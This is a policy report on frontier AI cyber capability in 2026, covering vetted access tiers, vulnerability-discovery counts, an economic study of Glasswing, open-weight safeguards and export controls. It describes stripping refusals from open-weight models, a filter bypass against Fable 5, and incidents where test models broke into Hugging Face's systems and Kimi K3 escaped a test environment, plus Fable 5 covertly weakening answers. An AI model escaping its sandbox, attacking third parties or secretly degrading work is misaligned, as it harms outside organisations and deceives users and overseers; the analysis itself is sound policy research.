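| Level of access | OpenAI: advanced cyber requests completed | Anthropic: attack scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Daybreak Blue or Defense Access | 2.0% | 4 of 50 |
| Daybreak Red or Red Team Access | 95.0% | 34 of 50 |

OpenAI counted how often its models carried out requests such as bypassing a login. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for the first two rows and GPT-5.6-Cyber for the third. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multi-stage attacks from CyScenarioBench. For both companies, the first vetted tier allows very little of this work and the next tier allows nearly all of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the scenarios with no safeguards. The Red Team filters therefore had no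 measurable effect on these tasks. At that tier, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring.

### A filtered version for everyone

Customers could use Fable 5 without approval, and they receive a message if its classifiers pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filters on Anthropic's later public models are similarly broad. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as blocking "most cyber work", although customers can still use the models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in source code they own.

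Fable 5 originally had a less visible restriction. When a customer asked for help building highly capable AI, Anthropic weakened the answer without telling the customer, for example by altering the prompt. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and other developers also objected. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic quickly changed course, and Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, notifying the customer either way. Notification matters at least as much in security work, because if a filter weakened a code review without notice, a defender might conclude that the code was safe.

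### What the restricted models found

The largest published count comes from a survey of Glasswing partners, who reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws have been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the total. The survey drew on 33 reports from partners, who classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot check most of the flaws behind either figure.

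Anthropic's open-source scans received more outside scrutiny. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 suspected high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Six security firms checked most of a group of 1,752, and Anthropic checked the rest. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

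The gap had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, examines Anthropic's public record of its scans. On 2 November, the record contained 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670, which suggests that other people are finding many of the same flaws while the reports are pending.

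Anthropic had not yet confirmed or disclosed many of the findings, and its record probably misses some fixes, so these figures do not mean that maintainers ignored more than 99% of the reports they received. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the company's record.

Report quality also depends on whether a person checks the findings first. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner sends its findings straight to open-source maintainers. The curl project rejected 19 of its 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. That is far worse than the 90.6% from May, although one project is too small a sample to judge the scanner by. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

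The main results for GPT-6 Cyber come from OpenAI. The company reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high severity. It says they also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

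Reports differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all of them. The Indian Express reports only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Indian Express account seems more likely so soon after launch. The evidence of fixes is firmer for the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI used it to find a serious Chrome flaw, which Google fixed and gave a public identification number.

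Mozilla's results give a rough idea of what the restricted model Mythos Preview added. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the public Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Did access make the difference?

The best independent evidence is an economic study that uses the public record of vulnerabilities instead of Anthropic's counts. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from using its models. It covers October 2025 to September 2026.

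The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose one group's disclosures grow from 20 to 50 a month, while the other's grow from 10 to 12.5. The first group has grown 2.5-fold and the second 1.25-fold. Dividing 2.5 by 1.25 gives 2, so the estimated effect is an increase of 100%. Mosk applies the same idea to all the firms at once:

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *βG*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

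*N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws that firm *i* disclosed in month *t*. *α*ᵢ captures lasting differences between firms, such as size, and *δ*ₜ captures changes that affect every firm in a given month. *G*ᵢₜ is 1 once the firm has access and 0 otherwise, and *ε*ᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The estimated *β* is 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

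Adding 1 to *N* keeps months without disclosures in the calculation, but it also makes growth look smaller for firms that disclose few flaws. That distortion could have exaggerated the result, because the Chinese firms averaged only 0.6 a month. Mosk repeated the analysis with a method that uses the raw counts, and the estimated effect was larger.

#### The selection problem

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software companies as partners rather than choosing at random, so the study is valid only if their disclosures would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms' without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before the launch. A test using a start date one year earlier also showed no effect.

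Those checks cannot rule out differences that began at about the same time as Glasswing. Unlike the Chinese firms, the American firms could also buy each new public model from American developers. Mosk allowed for a lasting advantage from February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and the effect remained. But stronger public models came out after April and may explain some of the later increase.

Mosk's second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, deals with this better because those firms could buy the same public models. The increase was about 40%, and the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from −5% to +107%. The comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June.

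The shorter period probably explains much of the fall from 120% to 40%. Even against the Chinese firms, Mosk's month-by-month estimates show increases of only about 27% and 68% in the first two months of access. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the 40 or more organisations with access that Anthropic did not name in April, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Cloudflare, for example, was not a named launch partner but had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May. Access to the restricted model probably increased disclosures, but how much of the increase it caused is uncertain.

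The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to about 32, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But this rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths if flaws without a named finder count as internal. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Some may have come from other Glasswing members, but many probably came from people using public models, so searches with Mythos Preview cannot directly account for all of the 120%.

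#### Repairs and attacks

Mosk found that despite the extra disclosures, Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, about as quickly as before. But the data cover only flaws that firms have disclosed. Those disclosures rose by about 470 a month across all 13 firms, while Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Many of these flaws were presumably still waiting for repair, and others may have been in private systems whose flaws are not made public.

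Before access, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After access, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. The number exploited did not change, and the share falls automatically when firms disclose more flaws but attackers exploit only as many as before. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but not that attacks became rarer. The data also do not show whether users installed the patches.

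### Refused requests and escaped models

The filters hinder the people they are meant to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models frequently refused requests from many defenders. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals before its successor raised the figure to 95%.

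Some of these refusals are deliberate. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a tool that decrypts Chrome's stored cookies, which can contain login details, without prompting the owner for permission. Most defenders would never need such a tool, and refusing it to an unknown customer is reasonable. OpenAI's percentages therefore show how strict the filters are, but not how often they block legitimate work. Measuring that would require a test on ordinary defensive requests.

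Vetting customers does not stop a model from causing harm when its developer runs it. Shivam describes such a case in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with their cyber refusals reduced. The models gained internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI had restricted who could use the unreleased model, but the attack involved no outside user.

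OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If real use resembled the tests, that would still mean about seven violations in every 10,000 runs.

The public filters can also fail, as the method reported in June for getting round Fable 5's safeguards suggests.

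### Defenders left outside

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote at the time that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand.

The choice of partners also affects competition. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, but many of their rivals were not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such large projects, but it was still running the programme in October.

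Firms controlled from China or Russia cannot join. Mosk counts Lenovo and TP-Link among the Chinese firms. The exclusion also affects people in other countries who use Lenovo laptops and TP-Link routers, because any flaw the manufacturer fails to find puts them at risk.

Most independent researchers who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software companies also lacked access to the restricted model. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. Their shift may have helped companies outside Glasswing by bringing experienced researchers to software that the model had not searched.

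#### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face may be the clearest case of a defender that lacked access when it needed it. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, says Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's agents with open-source models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

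This is a second-hand account from someone at another company, and it does not make clear whether Hugging Face lacked approval or the closed-weight models refused its requests. Faster vetting would help only if the problem was approval. The wider Cyber Verification Program came three months after the attack, and even its target of a reply within days would be too slow for a company that applied during a break-in. A company that has already downloaded a good open-weight model can use it immediately.

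Some security researchers similarly complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA. The 2% completion rate supports this complaint for advanced work such as testing exploits. It matters less for routine tasks such as code review, where Blue already removes filters that block public customers.

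### What the developers offer in return

Both companies subsidise some defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI supports a $1 billion programme to make access cheaper for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Prices have also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the credits ran out to $8 for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

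Credits mostly pay for model use, but Anthropic says the main shortage is of people to check findings and write patches. Models can help with both, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a change is safe. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) addresses this shortage more directly, because OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits provide engineers who review the model's findings and help repair the flaws.

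Anthropic will also give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one secret for months protects users less than it did. It will supply a patch or a temporary defence where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software.

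## Can dangerous capability be kept out of a model whose weights are public?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce vetting, monitoring or filters once the weights are public, so its precautions must be in place before release and survive whatever users later do to the model. Refusal training does not survive such changes, while leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up much better in biology. Hacking skill is harder to leave out because it is harder to separate from the ordinary programming skill that customers want.

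### Why refusal training does not last

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a harmful request, but mostly leaves intact the knowledge needed to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes this kind of late training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to comply with harmful requests. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, describes a practice called "abliteration", which removes a model's capacity to refuse.

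Removing a model's refusals need not make it less capable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers did this to the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its general abilities. Only one person has to do this work, because others can then download the altered model. "Uncensored" versions of several popular open-weight models were already online in 2025.

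Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can also weaken the safeguards unintentionally.

Some open-weight models can be misused without being altered. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

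### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects others to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train an equally good model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

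The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. They compared the model with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

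The altered model outscored o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was about level with o3 on average across another four tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

Neither change helped much in cyber security, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The altered model still scored below o3, and no model in the comparison could complete a cyber range without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

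OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. The group was also reassured that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what anyone could already download.

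#### Why the argument weakens as models improve

Both parts of this argument depended on the state of the field in 2025. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because o3 was not very dangerous. By late 2026, an open-weight model could score well below the best closed-weight models and still write working browser exploits, as GLM-5.3 does.

Comparison with models that are already public has a different weakness: small increases can add up. Suppose developers approve any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model. Ten successive releases could each pass this test and together raise the public level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. They also expect that even small open-weight models may reach "High" if progress continues.

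In cyber security, gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses in long tasks, and developers work hard to correct them because customers want models that can finish such tasks. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's cyber ranges, though only once in ten runs.

A worst-case test also covers only the methods that exist at the time. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They acknowledge that better scaffolds could have raised the scores. The specialised scaffold DoGNAVY-Exploit later at least doubled GLM-5.2's count of working exploits. A developer has to decide on release before such methods exist, and attackers can then apply each new one to every model already published.

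The test is also expensive. OpenAI used a training system that it describes as the best in the field, and a smaller developer that ran the same test with weaker tools could underestimate the danger. Testing also doesn't make a model safer, so a developer that gets a bad result still has to change the model or withhold the weights.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tested whether a model would continue to lack knowledge of a subject left out of its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

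Their filter works in two stages. The first checks each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two. This takes very little computation and clears more than 90% of documents. In the second stage, a small language model estimates whether each remaining document is dangerous or ordinary biology. The filtering took about 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total.

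The team measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that set, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, where models did not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on subjects unrelated to biology.

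The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one, and withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best earlier defences.

One of those defences, circuit breaking, further trains an existing model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. This costs far less than training a new model from filtered data. The table compares how the two methods held up.

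| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions directly | Holds | Holds |
| Trains the model on unrelated text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Trains the model on the missing subject | Mostly holds | Fails much sooner |
| Supplies the missing information with the question | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Retrains the model and supplies the information | Fails | Fails |

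Using both methods together gave broader protection, but no combination resisted the attack in the last row. Supplying the information may gain an attacker little if it is easy to find, because they could read it without a model. They may gain more if the material is scattered or hard to understand and the model can piece it together. The team also tried teaching models false biology to make the subject harder to relearn, but this gave no reliable extra protection and sometimes improved the filtered models' scores.

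#### How far the result extends

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the models' original training, so a well-funded group could try far more. The models were also small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on the public questions, which test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, which these experiments could not test.

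OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving. After removing both models' refusals, they found no clear difference in biology performance.

The two results are compatible. A model that reads about a technique 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it, but *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly every document on the subject. Filtering may therefore need to be nearly complete to have much effect, and filtering that thoroughly also removes some useful biology.

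### Can filtering work for hacking?

Much dangerous biology appears in documents that a filter can recognise by their vocabulary. Hacking skill is harder to isolate because it draws on ordinary programming knowledge. Investigating a crash and turning it into an exploit both require understanding how the program uses memory. A developer could delete published exploits and hacking manuals, but deleting everything that teaches memory management, networking and debugging would ruin the model's ability to program.

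A lack of facts may also be less of a bottleneck in hacking. Browsing hardly helped gpt-oss with the security puzzles, and the model mostly lacked persistence and skill with tools. Models learn such skills largely by practicing on tasks, so a developer that wants to limit hacking has to control those tasks as well as the training text.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits than on general benchmarks, which is some evidence that hacking skill can be separated from programming skill. The Decoder suggested that the cause was training on Claude's filtered answers, in which case Moonshot in effect filtered its data by accident. But GLM-5.3's rapid improvement over GLM-5.2 shows that further training can add the skill within weeks.

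#### Moonshot and Tencent

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering deliberately. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed hacking material from text used partway through training and from the tasks on which the model later practised, but kept the general programming tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

Moonshot also trained a similar version without these precautions, which makes its result more informative than most developers' safety claims. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and the released version scored 81.0%. The released version failed twice as many tasks, but still completed about nine for every ten that the unfiltered version did.

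The reduction could be larger on difficult tasks. If, for example, 75% of the tasks are easy enough for both versions to solve, the unfiltered version solved 62% of the rest and the filtered version 24%. The real split can't be calculated from Moonshot's totals. Easy tasks matter less for security because other public models can already do them.

Even with the reduction, K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3 on this test, so the filtering slowed the growth in the hacking capability of Moonshot's public models but did not reverse it. Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed-weight models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish a model as capable as a restricted one, making that capability available to everyone.

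Filtering seems to have done little harm to the model's ordinary programming ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. These are Moonshot's own figures, and an unfiltered version might have scored higher.

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more late training, so the filtering could not remove anything that Kimi K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot's reduction would survive retraining, because its models had never been trained on the missing material. Someone with suitable tasks and enough chips could give K3.1 Pro the training that Moonshot left out. Few criminals could retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a state could, and if the retrained model were published, others could use it without paying to retrain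 it themselves.

Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, released Hy4 on 4 November. The model has 770 billion parameters, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, and is much smaller than K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered its training data to remove exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems) and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It kept material on finding and repairing flaws.

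This division will probably make Hy4 less useful to defenders, who use reverse engineering to analyse malware and penetration testing to check their own networks. Attackers can still use it to find flaws, then write the exploit with another model. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that the model poses a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. That report will be more useful if Tencent also tested the model after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

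Independent evidence is missing for both models. In October, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights were released. They were released on 4 November, but no outside group seems to have published a test of the reduction since. A useful test would be to give K3.1 Pro and its unfiltered version the same extra training in hacking and measure how quickly the difference between them disappears. Moonshot would have to run this test itself or share the unfiltered version, which it has good reason not to publish.

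Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who says that removing offensive material strikes a good balance of cost and effectiveness but that no method can eliminate the risk. His assessment seems right for people who use the model as released, but it is still unknown how effective removal is against an attacker who can retrain the model.

### Warning, shrinking or withholding

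Z.ai tried to reduce the damage GLM-5.3 could do without changing the model's abilities. Ding and Anderson report that before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Such warnings require little more from a developer than some staff time and a short delay, which Z.ai planned to last two weeks.

An organisation that is warned of a particular flaw can permanently remove it by repairing the software. But the warning doesn't cover flaws that the developer did not look for, or software written after the release. Two weeks is also short by industry standards, since even Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws gives maintainers 30 days. If an organisation missed the two-week deadline, attackers could use the same model on the same software.

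A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep its largest one private. The smaller model is cheaper to run but somewhat less capable on every kind of task, not only the dangerous ones. But a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. CTC Sentinel notes that a small specialised model routinely outperforms a large general one within its own field. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with some help from Anthropic's researchers, built a Chrome exploit for about $20.

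Of these measures, only withholding the weights still lets a developer monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of the full version of its flagship Qwen model, a sharp change for a company whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Customers lose the benefits of holding their own copy of the full model. Alibaba may also gain commercially, because anyone who wants that model now has to use a service it controls.

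Safety was only one possible reason for these changes. They followed a Chinese government proposal in October to ban exports of offensive AI tools, and came as evidence of misuse was growing. That month, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to attack other companies. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

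Published weights cannot be taken back, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but Alibaba can still publish the new Qwen's weights next year if the risk turns out to be small. While other companies continue to publish, though, attackers can download GLM-5.3 instead, so Alibaba is withholding from them only what Qwen does better than the models already available.

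## What can export controls and other laws restrict?

The usual argument for a law that binds all developers is that one developer's caution achieves little while its competitors keep publishing. In 2026, the United States and China both turned to export law. The American order in June cut off access to two hosted models. China's October draft would control the transfer of weights and code, but not access to hosted models.

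### The American order of 12 June

Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also impose a control without writing a general rule, by sending one company an "is informed" letter specifying which exports need a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

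According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, an export control expert said the department had never used the 2018 power before. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

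The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence. This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could legally have kept their access, but they lost it too because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Companies that used the models also had to check for indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the control could extend to any internal tool or agent that passed a foreign colleague's requests to a controlled model, even if that colleague never logged in to Anthropic's service.

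#### What prompted it

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the government was denying foreigners a capability they could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

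Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the comparison doesn't resolve the government's reasonable worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, so a small bypass suggests that someone may find a larger one. The administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

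No agreed standard existed for judging how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. A government using this scale could still disagree about the scores, but it would have to say which score justified an order.

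#### How it ended

The department eased the control in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

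In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research.

#### Whether it was legal

The order's weakest point was treating remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The order's worldwide scope was just as unusual, because the military intelligence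 rule concerns particular countries.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also challenged the procedure. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

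An order can be effective even if the government's authority to issue it is doubtful. A developer whose main product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a court, and Anthropic's staff were meeting officials almost daily within the first week. On 26 June, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, without issuing an order. The company called this a short-term step.

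### Does orchestration remove the risk?

Sakana AI presented Fugu as protection against this kind of order because the orchestrator sends work to another supplier if one disappears. The claim is largely right for a control on one company. The June benchmark scores give a rough estimate of the performance lost. The best scores among Fugu's three named workers on each benchmark average 72.8, and this falls only to 71.4 without Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The loss would be concentrated in long software repairs, where the best remaining worker scores 58.6 instead of 69.2.

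But as The Decoder pointed out, several providers might restrict access together, and all three workers come from American companies. The department could cut off all three without a new law, by sending each company a letter. Suppose that each supplier has a 10% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.1%. If a single decision in Washington covered all three, the chance would be 10%, and having three suppliers would give no protection against it.

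Orchestration also does not avoid a control on a worker in the pool. Sakana is a foreign company, so an American developer would need a licence to serve it a controlled model. Without one, the orchestrator would have to drop that worker. A pool of downloaded open-weight models would keep working under any such control, but it would lack the closed-weight workers behind Fugu's published scores.

### China's draft

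On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 that concern AI, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

One of the bans covers AI that generates malicious code or alters it to avoid detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps discover vulnerabilities would need a licence if it meets other thresholds, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft rules are meant to separate attack tools from research tools, although the same general model can serve as both. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a model such as GLM-5.3, which writes exploits but was not built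 only for that.

A separate item would require a licence to export the core technology of the largest and strongest models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- *Training computation of at least 10²⁶ operations.* No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
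- *At least 2 trillion parameters.* Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 met this test, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.
- *A "global leading" level.* This means a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations of performance, specialised skills, usage, safety or training efficiency, among others. The draft names no ranking, so the test could catch a model that leads in one narrow field.

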